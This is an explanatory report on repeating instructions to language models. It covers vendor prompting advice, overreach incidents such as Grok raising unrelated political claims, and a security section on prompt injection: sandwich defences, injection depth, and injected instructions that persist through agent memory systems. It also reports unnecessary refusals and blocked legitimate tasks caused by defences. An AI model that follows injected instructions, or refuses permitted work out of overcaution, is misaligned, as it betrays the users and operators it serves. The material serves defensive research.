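Deleting old copies can cost more than keeping them, because the provider must reprocess everything after any change to the history. Removing a 60-token reminder from the start of a 30,000-token conversation would cost about 29 cents at these prices. Keeping it would take 19,500 more turns to cost as much. On Claude Fable 5.1, the deletion also invalidates the model's saved reasoning from later turns. Anthropic therefore tells developers to leave old reminders in the requests they send and let its software hide them.

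### What the model makers recommend

Advice on where to put instructions has differed between companies and changed over time. In 2024, Anthropic recommended putting long documents first and the question last, which improved responses by up to 30% in its tests (Willison, 2024, *Long context prompting tips*). Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still recommends that order for prompts of 20,000 tokens or more. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* similarly recommends putting specific instructions after a large body of data. Schmid's *Gemini 3 Prompting* adds that rules about behaviour should go in the system instruction or at the very top.

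OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* goes further for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that doesn't reason before it answers. It recommends putting instructions both before and after a long context, which worked better in OpenAI's tests than either position alone. A single copy worked better before the context than after it, the opposite of what Anthropic and Google advise. The companies may have tested different kinds of instruction, such as questions about a document and rules about format. Lavrenko's best arrangement also had one copy before the material and one after it, so two sources support this kind of repetition, though both used only two copies.

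The same guide includes a system prompt that repeats one rule many times. OpenAI wrote it for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, and used it to get its highest score on the test. The prompt tells the model to "keep going until the problem is solved", to stop only when it is sure the problem is solved, never to end its turn without a solution, to continue if the solution isn't perfect, and later to iterate until all the tests pass. OpenAI also reports that three instructions, on persistence, tool use and planning, raised its score by close to 20%. But that figure measures the effect of including the instructions, and OpenAI doesn't report a score for a prompt that states each of them once.

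#### Advice for newer models

By 2026, both companies were advising developers to shorten their prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) lists "Repeat yourself" among practices that no longer apply. Earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions, or were more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context, so Claude Code's system prompt explained some tools that the tool descriptions already covered. Anthropic removed this duplication as part of a much larger cut of over 80% of the prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

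This is good evidence that much of the old prompt was unnecessary for those models on coding tasks. It is weaker evidence about repetition, because Anthropic also removed examples, relaxed strict rules and moved some instructions into files that the model opens when it needs them. Coding evaluations might also fail to detect a drop in compliance with a rule like the broadband company's. The later advice for Fable 5.1, to repeat an instruction after every tool result, shows that even a newer model can need reminders about a particular habit.

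OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting with the smallest prompt that works, because instructions written for older models can add noise or make answers mechanical. *Using GPT-6.2* has no advice about placing instructions at both ends, but it says that, starting with GPT-6.2, one of OpenAI's interfaces places the contents of its "instructions" field after the conversation. OpenAI recommends using that field only for guidance on the current request and putting standing rules in a developer message at the start, where caching works. A company that upgrades without moving its rules could therefore see compliance change even though the wording and the number of copies stayed the same.

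#### Emphasis that newer models take too far

The companies' clearest warnings about instructions getting too much weight concern emphatic wording. Anthropic advises developers using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to replace "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". The stronger wording helped older models that used tools too rarely, but it may make these models use tools when they shouldn't. Old instructions against heavy formatting cause a similar problem with Fable 5.1. It already formats less than earlier models, so those instructions can suppress lists and headings that a reply needs.

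OpenAI warns that capital letters could make GPT-4.1 follow a rule too strictly. It also warns that a model told it "must call a tool before responding" may invent the information the tool requires if the user hasn't supplied it, and suggests adding an instruction to ask the user in that case. For GPT-5.5, it recommends reserving words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for rules that have no exceptions.

None of these warnings is about repeating a rule. But developers often repeat a rule for the same reason they put it in capitals, because an older model kept missing it. A newer model might plausibly over-apply the repeated rule too, though neither company reports testing this.

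### Standing instructions that spread too far

A well-known case of overreach in a deployed system involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The Associated Press described exchanges about HBO's name, video games and baseball that turned to violence against white farmers. The next day, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

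The broadband assistant showed a milder version of the same failure when it added a note about prices to a reply about a router. In both cases, the model followed an instruction in the prompt that was irrelevant to the question. The Grok case shows how visible this failure can become when one prompt controls a very large number of replies.

The Grok case doesn't show that repetition caused the failure. In its statement, xAI didn't give the wording of the change or say how often the instruction appeared. Every conversation includes the system prompt, so an instruction that appeared there once could have affected all of them. If the instruction told Grok to raise the topic whatever the user asked, the fault was in the instruction, which the model followed correctly.

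Repeated reminders in Anthropic's chat application also drew complaints. System prompts Anthropic published in late 2025 told Claude that a reminder might appear at the end of a user's message in long conversations. Claude was to follow it where relevant and otherwise continue normally. Users on Reddit complained that Claude became colder and more critical when the reminders appeared, and that it sometimes questioned their mental health without good reason. The reminders contained guidance on criticism and on signs of mental illness, so a single copy might have had the same effect. People who noticed no problem had little reason to post.

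### Applying this to a system prompt

Before repeating a rule, a developer should check that the original wording specifies when the rule applies and what it overrides. Okamoto and colleagues raised compliance by 76 points in one model with one sentence about priority, far more than any second copy did in Lavrenko's tests. The broadband company could replace "never quote prices" with "Don't quote prices for plans, even if the customer insists. You may explain amounts on the customer's own bill." This would remove the conflict with the bill rule.

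The next step is to measure whether the model drifts from the rule. If the assistant refuses to quote plan prices just as reliably at the twentieth turn as at the first, there is no drift for a reminder to correct. Drift is most likely with rules that ordinary replies don't reinforce, such as the price rule.

If the rule needs restating, the best time is when it becomes relevant. The company's software could look for words such as "cost", "price" and "cheaper" in the customer's message and attach the reminder only then. The router question would carry no reminder, so there would be no new opportunity for overreach. A word list will miss some requests, such as "is the faster plan worth it?", so the company might also add a reminder every few turns after the first several. Vectara's intervals are a reasonable place to start, but the company would need to test whether they suit its own model.

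The reminder should come after the customer's message, in a system or developer message if the platform allows it, and the model should see only the newest copy. The experiments support placing the reminder near the end of the context, but there is much less evidence for letting copies accumulate. Keeping only one copy also makes the rule easier to withdraw.

The reminder should be calmly worded and cover exceptions, for example: "If the customer is asking about plan prices, the rule from the start of this chat applies, along with any exceptions made since." Nobody has tested this sentence, and a label can have unexpected effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, rejected true reports because a note identified them as reprints. If a customer has an exception, it would be safer for the software to omit the price reminder.

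To test for overreach, the company should ask questions the rule doesn't cover and compare the system's answers with no reminders, with only the newest reminder, and with every reminder kept. Useful questions include how to restart the router, how fast the better plan is, why the March bill went up, and, from a customer who is allowed to know, what the basic plan costs. The testers should count unnecessary refusals and unprompted remarks about prices separately from compliance, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the price rule.

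These tests need more conversations than a quick check would include. If none of 150 replies about routers mentions prices, the true rate could still be as high as 2%, at a 95% confidence level. For a company with 10,000 such conversations a month, that would mean up to 200 replies with out-of-place mentions of prices. The company should also repeat the tests whenever it changes models, since the new model may apply a reminder too widely even if the old one needed it.

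## Security tests: restating the user's task, and injected instructions that persist

Agents read a lot of text that neither the user nor the operator wrote, and an outsider may have planted an instruction in it. Under the instruction hierarchy, an agent should never follow such a prompt injection, so this is one of the few conflicts with a clear right answer. Repetition can help the agent resist the injection or help the injection succeed. A developer can keep restating the user's task so that the agent sticks to it, but an injected instruction can also stay in the context, or keep returning to it, over many turns or sessions.

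### The sandwich defence

The sandwich defence restates the user's task after each piece of untrusted content, so that trusted text comes both before and after that content. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, tested a common version in which the software follows every tool result with a user message that begins "Please always remember that your task is" and then gives the task in full. After ten tool calls, the context holds eleven copies of the task, the last one right before the agent's next step.

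They tested it on three models with AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks in which an agent does tasks such as banking, shopping or managing files while some tool results contain an injected instruction. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested it on DeepSeek V4 Flash against attacks that adapt to the agent. Their toolkit adds injections to existing benchmarks, in this case AppWorld (a personal assistant), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (work on a command line). In the table, attack success is the share of attacks that achieved their goal, and task success is measured in runs without an attack.

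| Model | Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, sandwich | Task success, no defence | Task success, sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | AgentDojo | 39.5% | 34.1% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | AgentDyn | 53.4% | 56.1% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | AgentDojo | 11.7% | 6.3% | 48.5% | 44.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | AgentDyn | 17.6% | 11.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
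| Qwen3.8-27B | AgentDojo | 5.8% | 3.8% | 88.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | AgentDyn | 4.2% | 1.8% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AppWorld | 50.0% | 20.8% | 82.5% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | VitaBench | 45.9% | 24.7% | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Terminal-Bench | 44.4% | 22.2% | 82.2% | 68.9% |

The attack success rate fell in eight of the nine comparisons, by 14% to 58% of its original level. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Dhouib and colleagues ran each untrained defence only once, and AgentDojo has only 97 ordinary tasks, so Gemma's one-point drop there amounts to one task. On Terminal-Bench, the defence cut successful attacks from 20 to 10 out of 45.

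Success rates fell most for adaptive attacks, even though these should be harder to stop. The models and tasks also differed, so it isn't clear why.

Gemma's results are more informative about whether repetition adds weight. The user's task appeared several times, came last and had higher authority, yet the agent still carried out the injected instruction in a third to a half of the attacks. Restating the task barely changed how often Gemma completed it during an attack (64.4% with restating and 64.0% without on AgentDojo).

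One reason may be that many injected instructions don't compete with the user's task. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *INFUSE* that GPT-5 completed 94.3% of its tasks while under attack, yet 26.3% of the attacks succeeded. It often treated the injected instruction as a step the task required and did both. Reminding an agent to fix a bug therefore gives it no particular reason to refuse an extra instruction.

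Training reduced attack success far more than restating the task did. Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma to respond to a context containing an injection as it would have without one. Attack success fell to 1.0% on AgentDojo and 1.6% on AgentDyn, and task success was the same as under the sandwich defence.

### The cost on ordinary tasks

Restating the task can also lower a model's scores without an attack. Dhouib and colleagues ran the same three models on five tool-use benchmarks without injections. On BFCL, where each test can have several user turns, sandwiching lowered Gemma's score from 57% to 33%, Nemotron's from 30% to 19% and Qwen's from 50% to 46%. On Multi-Mission Tool Bench, where the user's requests change during the conversation, Gemma lost 3.8 points, Nemotron 8.8 and Qwen 1.7.

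A likely cause is that the software keeps restating the original task. Once the user has moved on to a second request, the restated task is out of date, but it has a user's authority and comes after the request it conflicts with.

That can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell on benchmarks where the task doesn't change. Nemotron's score dropped from 21.3% to 12.9% on WorkBench, where each test is one workplace task, and DeepSeek lost the most on Terminal-Bench. Perhaps an agent that rereads its full task after every step sometimes starts over or loses track of what it has done, but neither paper tests this. In MetaPI, sandwiching also raised token use by 9% to 22%.

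A developer can avoid the first problem by restating the user's current request. The software must then identify which request is current, which is easy when each message replaces the last one and harder when a user adds conditions over several turns.

### When a tool's output should change the plan

An agent can't ignore everything in a tool result that looks like an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to finalise payroll, and the payroll program reports that someone must validate the timesheets first. The agent should validate them, although the user never mentioned timesheets.

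MetaPI has a useful test for such cases, which is to check who owns a piece of text and what that owner may decide. A company may set the amount on a bill it sends, and a job applicant may describe their qualifications but may not tell the agent to hire them. The same document can therefore contain information the agent should use and an instruction it should reject.

Some defences against injected instructions also stop the model from finishing the user's task. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, a user asked the model to handle a password change from start to finish, and a tool emailed a verification code. The undefended Gemma read the code and finished the job, but a version trained to resist injections stopped and asked the user for the code. Models given ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses failed to finish any of seven such tasks, and those trained with SecAlign++, another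 method, failed to finish four. The researchers picked these tasks to illustrate the failure, so the counts don't show how common it is.

Those examples compare trained models only. The nearest evidence for the sandwich defence comes from AgentDyn, whose tasks can include helpful instructions from third parties. With the defence, task success fell by 1.7 points in Gemma, stayed level in Nemotron and rose in Qwen. This is roughly as expected, since restating a goal doesn't rule out any way of reaching it.

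A reminder that forbids something is riskier. Nguyen and colleagues tested one in INFUSE, a benchmark for agents that work through a command line. The opening prompt put the user's task in brackets and told the model to follow only that task. After every tool result, a two-sentence reminder told the model to follow the bracketed instruction and ignore any instructions in the output above. Read literally, the reminder also forbids validating the timesheets.

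The combination cut the average attack success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3% on tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable. Task completion rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. These figures are approximate because, for most models, the runs with and without the defence covered somewhat different sets of tasks.

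The experiment tested the repeated reminder and the rewritten opening prompt only together, so it doesn't show how much the reminder contributed. A second defence put labels around each tool result and followed it with a sentence telling the model not to obey untrusted data. This lowered attack success by 32.5 points, but it also combined a repeated sentence with another change, the labels. Both defences included instructions on how to treat the untrusted text, which the sandwich defence doesn't, and the content of those instructions may matter more than how often they were repeated.

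### A warning sent only when needed

Most tool results contain no attack, so a reminder after each one is usually unnecessary. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative called DART. It monitors the model's internal state as each message arrives and sends one warning when that state has moved far enough in a direction associated with harmful behaviour. The warning quotes the message that contributed most to this shift and tells the model not to carry out that step or the wider task.

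DART was tested on six open-weight models against two kinds of attack. In MT-AgentRisk, a user splits a harmful task into steps that each look acceptable. DART's specific, well-timed messages lowered average attack success there from 84% to 25%, compared with 55% for general safety guidelines that stayed in the context throughout. In ASEval, the harmful instructions appear within otherwise harmless work, and DART lowered attack success from 97% to 52%.

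The measure favours DART, though, because an attack counted as successful whenever the final reply wasn't a refusal, and the warning told the model to say it couldn't help. The detector caught every attack in MT-AgentRisk, yet the model still didn't refuse in a quarter of cases, despite receiving a specific warning. Qwen3-32B didn't refuse in about half. This suggests that models don't reliably follow a single recent, explicit instruction, even when nothing dilutes it.

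The detector flagged 12% of harmless conversations in MT-AgentRisk, and the share of harmless requests that the models didn't refuse fell from 93% to 85%. If the warnings caused that drop, roughly two in three misplaced warnings led to an unnecessary refusal. The conversations that set off false alarms may have looked more suspicious than most, so the same warning might cause fewer refusals elsewhere. But attaching it to every message would still be a considerable risk. The general guidelines, which were attached to everything, lowered the share by only about two points.

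### How an injected instruction keeps its influence

Repetition can also help an attacker. An injected instruction might gain influence because the context contains many copies of it, because one copy appears close to the model's next step, or because a memory system stores one copy and retrieves it when a related task comes up. Security papers often describe all three as persistence, but each requires a different defence.

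#### A copy close to the next step

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, injected an instruction into the result of one of the first five tool calls. GPT-4o-mini followed it in 60% of trials when it was in the first result and in none when it was in the fifth. Many of the agents had finished before they reached the injection, so this drop does not by itself show that later instructions have less influence. The last column below leaves those trials out.

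| Tool call with the injection | Attacks that succeeded, of 20 | Trials that reached the injection | Success among those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| 2nd | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| 3rd | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| 4th | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 5th | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Nearly all of the drop between the first and second calls comes from exposure. After that, the numbers are too small to conclude much from. No task needed more than three tools, so an agent reached a fourth or fifth call only by doing something extra. One of the two successes at the third position also came from an agent that called that tool first.

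We can learn little about recency from the study in any case. Whichever call returned the injection, it was the newest text in the context when the agent first read it. The amount of harmless text before the injection changed, but the distance between the injection and the model's next step stayed about the same.

Exposure also explains part of a difference between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injection at any position, but when the injection was in the first tool result, the model answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling a tool, so it never saw the injection. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and didn't comply. An attack success rate of zero can therefore mean that a model resisted the injection or that it never called a tool, and only resistance is a reason to trust it with tasks that require tools.

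Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first tool result would have prevented two-thirds of the successful attacks. That is true of these short tasks, but an agent that makes 40 tool calls would still read 39 uncleaned results, any of which could be harmful.

#### One copy in memory

Many agents save notes between sessions and load the relevant ones when a new task begins. An injected instruction can get into those notes. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested this in five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. They put one instruction into one tool result, then gave the agent ordinary tasks, each in a new context.

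In the hardest setting, the memory held about 50 harmless conversations before the instruction arrived. The table gives results for the tasks that followed.

| Memory system | Runs in which it saved the instruction | Later tasks in which it retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent followed it | Runs in which the agent followed it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 38% | 4.7% | 31% |
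| Graphiti | 100% | 5% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 48% | 19% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Memora | 97% | 44% | 5.3% | 45% |

Saving an instruction was therefore not enough to make it influence later tasks. Graphiti saved the instruction every time but retrieved it for only one later task in twenty. In one run of an earlier test, Yang and colleagues found that Graphiti had stored the exact text, but its search returned only short facts that didn't include the instruction. Mem0 failed to save about half of the instructions, perhaps because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session.

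The harmless history helped mainly by keeping the instruction out of the context. A-MEM and Memora retrieved the instruction over 30 percentage points less often than in similar runs without the history. Once either system had retrieved it, the agent followed it about as often as in those runs, a little over 10% of the time. A stored instruction, however old, is either absent from the context or freshly placed beside the new request, so this effect isn't attention dilution.

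The harmless sessions in that test came before the injection. To measure the effect of sessions after it, Yang and colleagues also looked at runs of up to 60 tasks without the long history. In four of the five systems, the agent followed the injected instruction less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten. In the fifth, Letta, the rate stayed at around 15%. Letta shows the model its core memory in every session, so anything stored there works much like a rule that software restates every turn. A stored instruction can therefore outlast several harmless sessions without anyone sending it again.

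Memory can also change an instruction's apparent authority. If the system summarises an outsider's email as a note about the user's preferences, an instruction that had no authority as tool output may later seem to come from the user.

#### Many copies

MemoryDojo inserted each instruction only once, but when the agent followed a stored instruction, the memory system could save a record of that session, which sometimes contained another copy of the instruction. In runs where all the tasks were of one kind, 13% to 32% of the sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved both the original and a later copy, depending on the memory system.

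For instructions that the researchers tuned to each memory system, that range rose to between 20% and 53%, and agents followed them more often. With A-MEM, the share of later tasks affected rose from 21% to 44%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies may make an instruction look like an established requirement. That's plausible, but the extra copies could easily be a result of agents following the instruction more often. An agent may leave another copy each time it follows an instruction, so an instruction that works better for any reason will end up with more copies. The tuned instructions were also worded differently.

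A direct test would vary the number of injected copies while keeping the wording and the position of the last copy fixed. None of these benchmark papers reports such a test. INFUSE's software can plant an instruction in several places, but Nguyen and colleagues give no results by number of copies. Yang and colleagues leave repeated injections to future work. The nearest evidence is Schuster and colleagues' experiment on repeated claims, but a model may respond differently to repeated commands, particularly if it was trained to distrust tool output.

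### What this implies for defenders

Since one copy can be enough, the first priority is to limit what gets back into the context. Once an agent has taken the facts it needs from a web page, the software can often drop the rest. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved notes out of the record it saves after each session, which prevents old memory entries from being saved again. A product could do the same.

Removing duplicates takes little effort and is worth doing even without proof that copies add weight to an injected command. In Metales and colleagues' simulated news stream, it reduced the number of false claims that models accepted. But it doesn't stop a single well-placed instruction, and it can remove useful information if the software treats two independent reports as duplicates.

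Tracking sources addresses more of the problem. Each stored note should record who wrote the original text, and software should preserve that record in any summary. The agent, or a program that checks its actions, can then determine whether the writer had the authority to decide the matter. For example, the broadband assistant can use a supplier's status page to tell a customer when an outage will end. If the same page includes a sentence saying that the assistant may now quote prices, the assistant should give that sentence no weight, whether it appears once, on every page, or in a memory retrieved a month later.
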